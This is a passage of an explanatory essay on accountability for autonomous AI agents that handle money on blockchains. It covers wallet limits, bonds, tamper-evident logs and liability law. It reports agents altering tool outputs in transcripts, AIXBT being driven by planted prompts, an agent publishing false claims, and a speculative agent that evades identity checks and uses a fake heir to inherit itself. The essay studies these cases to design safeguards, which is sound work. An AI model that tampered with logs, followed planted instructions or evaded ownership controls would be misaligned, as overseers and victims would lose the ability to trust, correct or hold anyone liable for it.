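ETHOS would use soulbound tokens, which an owner can't transfer, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. For example, an agent could prove that it had passed an audit without publishing the whole report. Decentralised courts would settle disputes, and special legal entities with compulsory insurance would cover harm.

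Some of these proposals would fix weaknesses in ERC-8004. A soulbound token would stop an operator from selling an agent's good record to a fraudster by transferring the token, but the operator could still hand over the private key. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a commercial reason to find out who runs each agent and how risky it is.

But ETHOS is a conceptual proposal, and its hardest problem is getting people to join. Ines's agent manages money, which would probably put it in the high-risk group. If an audit cost more than the small sum she trades, she would be tempted to register the agent as a personal assistant or not register it. A fraudster would have even less reason to register honestly. A DAO can remove an agent from a list, but banning it and imposing severe penalties takes a government, or at least enough websites, exchanges and hosting companies that refuse unregistered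 agents. A global registry would also require countries to agree on what counts as manipulation, which seems unlikely.

### Should operators have to give their names?

Naming operators publicly would put some of them at risk. Someone might run an agent that publishes evidence of official corruption, or one that answers questions about contraception in a country where that is dangerous. Others would face harassment over something their agent said. On a blockchain, connecting a name to a wallet also exposes every payment made from it.

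One answer is to seal the operator's identity. A registrar would check Ines's documents and give her agent a credential without her name on it. The registrar would encrypt her name and split the decryption key with a second body, so that neither could read the name alone. The exchange would take its evidence to a court and learn Ines's name only if the judge found the case strong enough.

This is much better than a public list, but it requires trust in the registrar and the courts. A leak could expose thousands of operators at once. Moltbook, for example, exposed 35,000 email addresses within weeks of its launch. A government that controls the courts could also order them to unseal whatever it wanted, so a dissident would need a registrar and a second body in other countries.

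Relying on official documents creates further problems. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that its design would exclude people without the required state identity. It also acknowledges that a state could cut someone off by revoking that identity, a power no platform has across the whole web.

Court orders are also too slow and expensive for most complaints, so a registrar could forward messages to operators without unsealing their identities. Ines might find the exchange's complaint when she woke up, delete the posts and publish a correction without giving her name. The exchange would need a court only if she ignored the message or refused to pay compensation it wanted. An agent that posts train times hardly needs even a sealed identity, but an agent that takes deposits from strangers should have one before it accepts any money.

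## Which limits can be built into an agent's account in advance?

An operator can program an agent's account to refuse payments that are too large, go to an unapproved recipient or are signed with an expired key. These limits act before a payment becomes irreversible. They keep losses small, but they rarely fix the mistake or break-in that caused a loss, and operators can leave them out.

### How a wallet checks a payment

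A smart-contract wallet puts a program between an account's private key and its money. Under ERC-4337, the main Ethereum standard for such wallets, the agent signs a request instead of an ordinary transaction. Services called bundlers collect these requests and send them to a shared contract, which runs the wallet's checks before carrying them out. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that creating a basic wallet of this kind uses about 18 times as much gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation) as a simple transfer. A newer standard, EIP-7702, lets an ordinary account use a wallet program. The account's original key can still override that program, so the agent's operator shouldn't give the agent that key.

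Limits can also be set outside the wallet program. The survey *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026) describes token allowances, which let an agent spend up to a fixed amount of one token, and service contracts that accept only certain instructions from the agent. An allowance is simpler than a wallet program, but it doesn't refill each day or cover the agent's other tokens.

Suppose Ines puts $2,000 into a smart-contract wallet. She keeps the main key and gives her agent a session key, a temporary key that can only place trades and expires at the end of December. The agent may trade on two approved markets, up to $200 a day in total. Any trade that would exceed that limit needs Ines's signature and a 24-hour wait. A friend acts as guardian, with a key that can pause the wallet but can't spend from it.

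On the night of the false rumour, the agent tries to sell $1,500 worth of the small exchange's token. The wallet checks the session key, which is still valid. This check would stop a thief who had found last year's key, or an agent that tried to change the wallet's rules. A thief with this month's key would pass the check until Ines cancelled the key.

The order goes to an approved market, so it passes the recipient check too. That check would block a payment to a stranger's address, but not a bad trade on an approved market. A thief could even trick the agent into buying a worthless token that the thief is selling there.

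The daily cap blocks the sale because $1,500 is more than $200. The wallet has to keep a running total, since a limit on each payment alone would let the agent split the sale into eight orders. The agent can still sell $200 worth tonight and another $200 worth tomorrow.

The $1,500 order now joins the 24-hour queue, and Ines can cancel it when she wakes up. A delay on its own protects only people who check the queue, and it makes urgent trades useless. Requiring her signature as well is safer, because the sale doesn't go ahead if she does nothing.

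But a second signature helps only if the signer knows what she is approving. Attackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 although its wallet required several people to sign. Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025) recounts that the attackers had tampered with the screen that showed the signers the transaction. Ines could make a similar mistake without any hacker if she relied on the agent's explanation that the exchange had gone bankrupt.

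If Ines can't be reached, her friend, as guardian, could pause the wallet before the agent sells another $200 worth, but couldn't undo the first sale. *The Agent Economy* (2026) adds that a programmable wallet can include a recovery procedure, so that its owner can replace a stolen key and keep the account. A thief who stole the guardian's key could keep freezing the wallet, but the money would stay in it.

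None of these checks would have stopped the agent from posting the false claim on Mastodon and Nostr, because a wallet only checks payments.

### Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 gift

In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 when it meant to give about $300. Its operator, pashpashpash, had given it a wallet containing $50,000, access to trading services and a Twitter account, according to the operator's article *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and sent the agent 5% of the supply, or 52 million tokens.

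The agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and give it to people who begged for money online. One night its session crashed because a software tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. The operator had to start a new session, and the agent relearned its habits from old conversations but not how many tokens it already owned. When someone asked for $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth and only then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent all of it.

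A cap of $2,000 a day would have covered the gift and the three $500 fees that, according to pashpashpash, the agent paid to strangers the same day. It would have kept at least $448,000 of the $450,000 in the wallet. The real loss is harder to measure because the recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 for the tokens. SolanaFloor suggests there were too few buyers for a quick sale of that size.

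The cap would have worked only if it covered tokens that the operator had never bought or planned for. A limit on the original $50,000 would not have stopped the gift. A limit in dollars also requires a price for every token, which a smart contract has to get from an outside data service called an oracle. Oracles can fail, and *Toward Web 4.0* mentions a misconfigured one that cost the lending service Moonwell $1.78 million. A safer rule would block any token that the operator hasn't listed.

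A cap would also not have corrected the agent's mistaken belief about its balance. A better check for this case would compare the payment with what the agent intended. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) identifies this comparison as a key challenge for agents that handle money. If the agent had been required to state its intent before each transfer, in this case "a gift of $300", the wallet software could have detected that 52 million tokens were worth 1,500 times as much.

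### The AIXBT break-in

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost money because someone broke into its control panel. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker got in at 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts, and the agent sent 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported the same day that the attacker might have tricked the agent through social media posts. AIXBT's maintainer denied that anyone had manipulated the agent and blamed the break-in. The team then paused the panel, changed servers and moved to new keys.

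The same $2,000 cap would have saved about $104,200 that day. If nobody had noticed the break-in, the attacker could still have taken $14,000 in a week, so the cap would mainly have given people time to respond. The cap would have saved nothing if the attacker could have raised it from the same control panel. The key that changes a wallet's limits should therefore be on a different device from the software that gives the agent its instructions.

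| Limit | Lobstar Wilde | AIXBT |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 daily cap | Saves at least $448,000, if it covers the unexpected tokens | Saves about $104,200, if the panel can't raise it |
| Approved recipients | Stops the transfer, but also the agent's intended gifts | Stops the transfer, if the panel can't add a recipient |
| Expiring key | No help | Little help while the agent's key is valid |
| One-day delay for large sums | Helps if the operator checks the queue | Probably helps, since the team responded that day |
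| Second human signature | Helps if the person reads the amount | Helps if the person approves outside the panel |
| Guardian who can pause | Too late for a single transfer | Protects only what is left |

A list of approved recipients would have been the best defence for AIXBT's wallet, because the team used it to build model portfolios and had little reason to pay strangers from it. Lobstar Wilde's operator wanted the agent to pay strangers, so a cap on the amount it could send would have been more suitable.

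### How large does a bond have to be?

Wallet limits mainly protect the money in the wallet. To protect other people, an operator can post a bond, which is money that a smart contract holds and pays out if someone proves the agent did harm.

Suppose a dishonest operator could gain G from a fraud. Let p be the chance that somebody detects and proves it, and B the size of the bond. If the operator keeps the gain even after being caught, the expected profit is

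G − p × B

and fraud doesn't pay when p × B is greater than G. With a gain of $10,000 and a 20% chance of detection, the bond must exceed $50,000. If the victim can also recover the $10,000, a bond above $40,000 is enough. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, derived both conditions for companies that falsify supply-chain records, and recommends the larger bond where nobody can take the gain back. That is the safer assumption for blockchain payments too.

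The bond must be larger if the system sometimes punishes honest operators by mistake. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) shows that deterrence depends on how much more often the system punishes cheats than honest operators. If honest operators lost their bonds 5% of the time, a 20% chance of catching a cheat would deter only as much as a 15% chance without such mistakes, and the bond would have to exceed about $66,700.

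Collusion among checkers can defeat a bond of any size. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed market for agents, three checkers repeat a piece of work and the majority decides whether the agent did it properly. If two of them collude, the paper puts the chance of detection, p, at zero, so the expected penalty, p × B, is also zero however large the bond, B, is.

Large bonds also discourage honest people. At 5% interest, locking up $50,000 costs $2,500 a year, which is more than Ines has in her agent's wallet. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) warns that requiring a bigger stake could backfire by making honest work unattractive if tying up the money costs more than an agent earns in fees. A spending cap reduces what a fraud can gain, so a smaller bond can deter it. If an agent could take only $200 of its customers' money before they noticed, a bond just over $1,000 would be enough at the same 20% chance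 of detection.

This calculation applies only to operators who might cheat on purpose. Lobstar Wilde's operator had nothing to gain from the mistake, and a bond wouldn't have fixed the crash. When an accident hurts other people, the bond is used to compensate them, so it has to be large enough to cover the harm.

### Keeping a record that the operator can't rewrite

A blockchain records what an agent paid, but not what it was trying to do. It may also omit requests that the agent's wallet refused, because a wallet can reject a request before it reaches the ledger. Repeated refusals can be an early sign of trouble, and an operator who wants an audit trail has to log them separately.

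The agent shouldn't be able to edit that log. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) cites an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which found that agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The operator also has a motive to edit the log if its contents would cost them money.

Their insurance scheme combines a log with a bond. The company that provides an agent promises, for example, that the agent will email only people on a certain list, and backs the promise with a bond. Software around the agent records each tool the agent uses, the details of the request, the result and any permission the user gave. After every record, the software computes a hash of the log so far, signs the hash and sends it to the user. It also stores some of these hashes on a blockchain. If anyone later changes an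 entry, the log no longer matches the hashes.

A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim with a small deposit. The provider has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, which runs a program to check it against the promise. If the log is missing or altered, the user wins automatically, which gives providers a strong reason to keep good records. Recording a session costs less than one cent in blockchain fees.

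In tests on three sets of tasks, the scheme detected 63.6% of runs in which an agent broke a rule, and raised false alarms in 6.7% of runs without a violation. It detected over 90% of cases in which an attacker had successfully planted instructions for the agent, but only 16% to 19% of violations in customer-service tasks, partly because customers gave consent in ordinary conversation, which the program couldn't interpret. When Hua and colleagues added a tool that asked for permission and recorded the answer, detection rose to around 60% in those tasks and to 79.8% overall, with false alarms at 7.4%.

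Better logs could therefore allow smaller bonds. If every harmed user filed a claim and these rates held in practice, deterring a $10,000 fraud would take a bond of about $17,600 with ordinary logs and about $13,800 with the improved ones.

That is probably optimistic for a dishonest provider, because the scheme assumes the provider records events faithfully. A provider could also break its promise on purpose, pose as the user and claim the reserve before real victims do. Only people registered for a session can claim, so the exchange that Ines's agent defamed would get nothing.

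### Who judges harm that happened off the blockchain?

A smart contract can check on its own whether an agent sent tokens to a forbidden address, but somebody has to supply the evidence if the agent deleted a company's database.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes that an agent's operator agree in advance what counts as damage, how to repair it and how much each deleted row or minute of downtime is worth. After a failure, the system tries to restore the data, and the victim claims for any remaining damage. A well-documented claim succeeds unless someone challenges it, which anyone may do within a set period by putting up their own money.

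How the claim proceeds depends on who vouches for the evidence. A record that anyone can check, or that the database company has signed, can trigger automatic payment. If only the operator's software signed the record, the claim goes to arbitration, for example by Kleros, a service whose jurors qualify by depositing tokens. If the victim has only their own account of events, the outcome depends on a default rule in the contract.

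In simulated database accidents, this arrangement cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and automatic repair alone. An ordinary escrow company applying the same payment rule did just as well. With the blockchain version, though, the victim doesn't have to trust one company to hold the deposit and pay out.

The scheme needs people to check claims, but small claims may not be worth their time. Suppose both sides deposit $100 and checking a claim takes $20 worth of work. A challenger expects to profit only if they are more than 60% sure that the claim is false. With $25 deposits, they would have to be more than 90% sure. In the simulation, losses rose about fivefold when nobody challenged inflated claims.

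Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, because nobody can reliably repair or price these in advance. That rules out the Lobstar Wilde and AIXBT losses, as well as Ines's false claim about the exchange. The restriction is sensible, but it leaves many of the harms most typical of agents on open networks to human arbitrators or courts. Cochinescu similarly argues that the contract shouldn't assign blame when two companies' signed records contradict each other.

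### What existing systems offer

Wallet software can already enforce most of these limits. Gong lists spending caps, time limits, approved recipients, cancellable permissions and human approval above a threshold. Gong also recommends enforcing firm limits close to the wallet and leaving questions of judgement to people and software outside the blockchain. This division is right because a contract can reliably count dollars but can't verify a rumour.

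Common standards are less developed. *Toward Web 4.0* found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final in 2026. Unfinished standards can still be widely used, as ERC-4337 is, but projects often make their own security assumptions. Combining ERC-4337 with EIP-7702 also creates weaknesses that neither has alone.

Alqithami compared more than 20 systems and proposed two shared formats to fill the gaps. One would record what a transaction is meant to achieve, which might have helped Lobstar Wilde. The other, a "Policy Decision Record", would record which rules a wallet applied to a request and the resulting decision, so an auditor could check different wallets in the same way.

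Some protections are in the agent's software instead of its wallet. *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents that scores the risk of each proposed transaction and blocks it if the score is too poor. Such a check can consider market conditions that a simple wallet rule would ignore. But the paper also notes that agents often need access to users' private keys, and a thief who copies a key can pay from another program that has no such check.

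Operators set most of these limits, including ElizaOS's threshold. Surveys of products and standards can show which limits are available, but not how many operators use them.

### Who could make operators use limits?

Even careful operators leave limits out. Lobstar Wilde's operator understood how agents lose their memory and still, by his own account, "had an oversight that cost real money." Wallet makers could help people like him by giving every new agent wallet a low daily cap and a session key that expires after a month. Operators could raise the cap, but only deliberately. A dishonest operator would turn the cap off or use a different wallet.

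Markets are better placed to insist on limits, because a wallet's program is usually public on the blockchain and a market can check it for a cap or a bond before accepting an agent's order. *AgentCity* would require a minimum stake from agents that take part in its market, and Hua and colleagues suggest that organisations could demand insured promises before they buy an agent. The market would also have to make sure that the operator can't remove the limit right after the check, for instance by accepting only wallets whose rules can't be loosened without 48 hours' public notice. The requirement wouldn't affect what the agent does elsewhere, and markets that earn fees on every trade may not want to turn customers away.

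Compute sellers could require a deposit before hosting an agent that controls money. Verifying the agent's spending limits would be harder, because a customer could show the seller a wallet with strict limits and let the agent spend from another. The deposit requirement would not cover agents run on home computers.

Any compulsory limits should depend on whose money is at risk. A $200 daily cap would barely affect Ines, while a $50,000 bond would end her hobby. Markets could reasonably require a cap for every agent, and a bond only for agents that hold other people's money.

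## Who is liable when an agent causes harm, and what if no owner can be found?

An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't be sued, so anyone it harms has to bring a claim against a person or company behind it. Ordinary contract and negligence law often gives them a workable claim if they know who the operator is. Otherwise, the only people they can identify may have no legal duty to cover a purely financial loss.

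### The operator

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, and both must be legal persons. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which US courts often follow, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was pursuing private business, but someone who uses a program can't make that argument about the program.

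Contract law takes a similar approach. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person knew about the deal or reviewed its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. If Ines's agent orders a $900 computer while she is asleep, she still has to pay. The shop must prove that the order came from her agent, and a signed grant of permission or a login record would help.

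The uniform act lets people undo some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's software, but it does not let Ines undo her own agent's mistakes. For those, she would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which helps mainly when the other side knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

Trades between programs can be binding even at prices far from the market price. In 2017, after a fault at the Singapore exchange Quoine, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that it had no right to do so. The judges looked at what the programmer had known, which made sense for software that follows fixed rules, but a programmer's knowledge is a poorer guide to what an AI agent will do.

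A company that puts a chatbot on its own website would struggle to deny responsibility for it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after they had travelled. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

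In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for what its chatbot had told a customer. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and made negligently, and that reasonably relying on it caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission".

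The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have had little in common with an AI agent. Moffatt also knew whom to sue, while someone who relies on a false reply from an agent on Nostr may have only a public key to go on.

Ines had no contract with the exchange that her agent defamed, so the exchange would have to sue her for something other than breach of contract, such as defamation or negligence. To prove negligence, it would have to show that Ines owed it a duty of care, that she was careless, and that her carelessness caused a foreseeable loss. She might argue that the agent wrote the post by itself.

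Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The bill that created it, AB 316, passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The section doesn't make anyone liable, though. Ines could still argue that she couldn't have foreseen the post, that something else caused the exchange's losses, or that another person was partly at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may prove very narrow, because a lawyer can easily change "the agent did it alone" to "my client couldn't have foreseen it". The exchange has a good reply to the foreseeability argument. Language models are well known for making false statements, so anyone who lets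 one publish market news without review should expect some.

Fraud is harder to prove than carelessness because it usually requires a person who knew that a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If an agent makes a false statement that its operator neither wanted nor expected, there may be no such person.

### Software authors and model developers

If the operator can't pay, a victim might try to sue whoever wrote the agent's software or trained its model. A negligence claim against them faces obstacles because the operator chose how to use the software, and because courts in the US and England rarely make a careless defendant pay for a stranger's purely financial loss. A model company that kept serving an account after credible reports of fraud would have a weaker defense than one that knew nothing.

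Product liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

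Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules should help a great deal with agents, because a victim can rarely explain why a language model made a particular choice.

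But the directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only people can claim. Companies can't.

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Switches off a home's heating, and someone falls ill | Yes |
| Deletes a person's family photos | Yes, unless they can restore them for free |
| Deletes a company's database | No |
| Cheats a buyer out of money | No, because the loss is purely financial |
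| Leaks private messages | No, though data protection law may |
| Defames an exchange | No |

Most harm that agents have done on open networks so far falls into the uncovered rows of the table. Victims may still have a claim under national law, but they usually have to prove fault.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent toolkit isn't liable for its defects, but a company that builds the toolkit into an agent it sells is liable for them. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for most purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. Supply can also be commercial when the product is free, so courts may have to decide case by case whether the exclusion protects a company that gives away a model.

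Someone who builds an agent for their own use counts as its manufacturer, but is exempt from liability unless they put it on the market or first used it in the course of a commercial activity. That probably protects Ines, who is a hobbyist, but it might not protect a firm that built an agent to run its online shop.

A manufacturer that can still update its product remains responsible for defects that its software or updates introduce after the sale. A company that gave up control to avoid this responsibility might still be liable, because a court could treat the lack of any way to correct the agent as a defect.

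The directive also helps victims who can't find anyone to sue. If a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself, and some online marketplaces face the same rule. The three-year deadline for suing starts only once the victim knows, or should know, who the responsible company is, although most claims expire after ten years regardless. These rules help someone who bought an agent from a shop, but not someone harmed by a stranger's home-made agent online.

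Not every EU country will be ready on 9 December. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Spain and Greece, among others, had made no known public progress by then. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that parliament passed the law and that the new rules start on time. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The directive also covers only products that reach the market after 8 December, so older products stay under the old rules.

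Countries may also differ on proof. Lanphear and colleagues point out that Finland and Sweden left the word "excessive" out of their drafts, so victims there might need to show only that proof was difficult. The directive doesn't expressly allow this, and the courts may have to decide whether it is permitted.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* records.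 The directive would have helped victims with financial losses, whom the product rules leave out, but they would still have had to find someone to sue.

### People who hold an agent's token

Some agents have tokens whose holders vote on what the agent does and share its profits. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to. Any one partner may then have to pay the partnership's whole debt from personal savings. Two federal courts in California have applied this rule to DAOs, which are groups that make decisions by token vote. These rulings would be a natural starting point for a claim against an agent's token holders, although neither DAO ran an AI agent.

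The first case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), followed the theft of about $55 million in 2021 from users of bZx, a trading and lending service. Nineteen named victims sued for negligence, and the US District Court for the Southern District of California let the claim go ahead against some of the alleged partners. Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) explains that, in theory, every holder of the voting token could be liable, even those without any real control. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* reports that the court was unimpressed by a co-founder's comment that turning bZx into a DAO would help it avoid regulators.

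bZx's successor, Ooki DAO, then lost a case to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives. The CFTC treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that a court can sue under its own name, and served the legal papers through a chat box on its website. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the court entered a default judgment, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close. The CFTC counted as members those who had voted with their tokens. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected, partly because this would discourage people from voting. That is a serious drawback for an agent, since holders who vote may be the only people who can correct it.

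The second court looked more closely at who counts as a partner. Andrew Samuels had lost money on tokens of Lido, a service that lets people earn rewards by helping to run Ethereum, and argued that Lido had sold the tokens illegally. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025), a company that appeared on the DAO's side replied that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management". In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument and allowed the claims against the DAO and three large investors to continue. It dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, who allegedly did little more than buy tokens.

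This suggests that taking part in decisions matters more than owning a token. But *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that every Lido token carries a vote, so it's hard to say where partnership begins. The bZx and Lido rulings also came before any trial, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's facts are true. They establish that such claims can proceed, but not that any token holder has to pay. The latest entry in Law360's list of news about the Lido case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*, is from January 2025 and concerns which lawyers should lead it.

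### A fraud by an agent with 3,000 token holders

In a hypothetical case, an agent with an anonymous operator sells graphics cards online. Marta, who lives in California, pays it $12,000 in a stablecoin for cards that never arrive, and 39 other buyers each lose the same amount. The agent runs on a free toolkit that volunteers wrote and uses a large US company's model. The agent's 3,000 token holders share its profits and can vote on what it sells. Two investment funds proposed the graphics-card business and voted for it. Most of the other holders have never voted.

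Marta's simplest claim is against the operator for breach of contract. She can prove that the agent offered the cards, that she paid, and that they never arrived, and it doesn't matter whether a human knew about the sale. US courts would let her sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from companies that might know the operator's name. If none of them does, she can't pursue the operator even though her claim is good.

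The volunteers are easy to find, but they had no contract with Marta and wrote a general-purpose tool that thousands of people use honestly. It's hard to see what duty they broke. The model company has plenty of money, but it has a similar defence unless Marta can show that it knew about the fraud and kept helping.

That leaves the 3,000 token holders. Split equally, Marta's loss comes to $4 each, which is too little to justify suing them all. Partnership law lets her claim the full $12,000 from one partner instead. The two funds are the obvious choices because they are identifiable, have money and steered the business. She would usually have to try the partnership's own assets first, in this case the agent's wallet. A fund that paid her could ask the other partners to contribute, but it would have the same trouble finding them.

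| Marta's claim against | How strong is it? | What is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, for breach of contract | Strong | A name |
| The operator, for fraud | Depends on what they intended | A name and evidence |
| The toolkit's authors | Very weak | A law that makes them liable |
| The model company | Weak, unless it knew | A law that makes it liable, or evidence that it knew |
| The two funds | Fairly good | A final ruling on who counts as a partner |
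| Holders who never voted | Weak | Names, and probably the law as well |
| The agent | None | Legal personality |

Someone who bought the token after the fraud would not be personally liable for it under California's partnership rules. People who hold a joke token that an agent only promotes, as Truth Terminal promoted GOAT, would not be liable either, because they don't own a business together.

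If somebody can identify the operator, Marta can bring her best claim under existing law. Better identification of operators would probably help victims of this kind of fraud more than a special law on AI liability. A new law would matter more if she wanted the model company to pay, but it would be hard to justify making the company liable for every fraud by a customer that it didn't know about and couldn't reasonably have discovered.

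### When there is no owner to sue

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes an "accountability gap", where nobody can identify a responsible person, from an "incapacitation gap", where people know who is responsible but punishing that person doesn't stop the system. Its example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A Dutch court sentenced the service's co-founder, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024, but the program kept running on Ethereum.

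Hu and Rong argue that either gap defeats rules that work by telling somebody what to do. This is too strong where the aim is compensation, because a person who can't stop an agent can still pay for the damage it does, and the prospect of paying may deter others from launching one. They also cite research showing that US sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash because other businesses stopped dealing with it, so the law had much more effect through those businesses than through Pertsev.

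Marta can identify the toolkit's authors and the model company, but the law probably doesn't require them to pay her. This is a third problem, separate from the two gaps.

An agent can also lose its owner after launch. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) compares such agents to feral animals, which descend from domesticated ones but live without human control. The owner might die or lose the keys, or the members of a DAO might stop participating. The agent keeps running until its money runs out and then freezes, but anyone can revive it years later by sending it more.

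Death doesn't cancel existing debts, so if Ines died the day after her agent defamed the exchange, the exchange could generally claim against her estate. A victim of something the agent did a year later would find it much harder to recover anything. If her heirs had found the agent and kept it running, they would have become its operators. If they had never heard of it, they would have done nothing wrong, and they might already have divided up her money.

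Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, to explore a solution. It requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, the community votes on a new owner, and if the vote fails, the agent becomes common property.

They then looked for ways to exploit their own rules, using language models to both attack and defend them. Thieves could bribe people to declare a living owner dead. Someone could hide a death and keep collecting the agent's earnings, or kill an owner to trigger the transfer. Each fix brings back notaries and courts, which blockchains were supposed to replace. In the last round, the agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and uses a fake heir to inherit itself.

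This is speculation, not evidence that any agent would or could do this. But it shows that an inheritance rule is only as reliable as the identity checks behind it.

As a simpler safeguard, an operator can give the agent a key before launch that expires unless the owner renews it every month. Hu and Fangting dismiss the option of terminating an orphaned agent because the infrastructure has no off switch, but an expiring key would provide one. Nobody has to certify a death, and if a living owner forgets to renew the key, the agent pauses until they notice. This won't work on operators who want their agents to outlive them, but it would deal with most of those who hadn't considered that possibility.

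### Should whoever launches an agent always pay?

Under strict liability, the person who launched an agent would have to pay for the harm it caused, even if they had been careful. The law already treats keepers of dangerous animals this way. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a keeper who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes over, so Hu and Fangting's claim that nobody is responsible for harm by feral animals isn't true everywhere. A rule like England's would stop people from escaping liability for an agent by giving up their keys. Anyone who revived a frozen agent could become responsible for it from then on.

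It's fairer to make whoever launches an agent pay for harm they couldn't have predicted than to leave the loss with the victim, because the launcher chose to take the risk and usually hopes to profit from it, while the victim had no say. But this rule could discourage people with harmless projects, such as a bot that posts train times, so lawmakers could limit it to agents that control more than a certain amount of money or that their operators can't stop.

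Money is the bigger difficulty. Let r be the yearly chance that an agent causes harm H, q the chance that victims find the operator, and A everything the operator owns. The operator can expect to pay

q × r × (the smaller of A and H)

a year. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of causing $500,000 of harm, its operator owns $20,000, and victims have a one in four chance of finding them. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the operator expects to pay only $100. A safeguard that costs $1,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent $5,000 of expected harm. It would save the operator $50, so an operator who cares only about money won't buy it.

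### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would fix much of this. An insurer that covered the full $500,000 would have to charge at least $10,000 a year, or $5,000 with the safeguard, so the operator would have good reason to spend $1,000 on the safeguard. Insurers could also require a spending cap or a way to pause the agent, and check that it worked.

An insurance policy could be tied to the agent's public identifier, so that victims could claim from the insurer without knowing the operator's name. The insurer would know the name and could try to recover the money from the operator.

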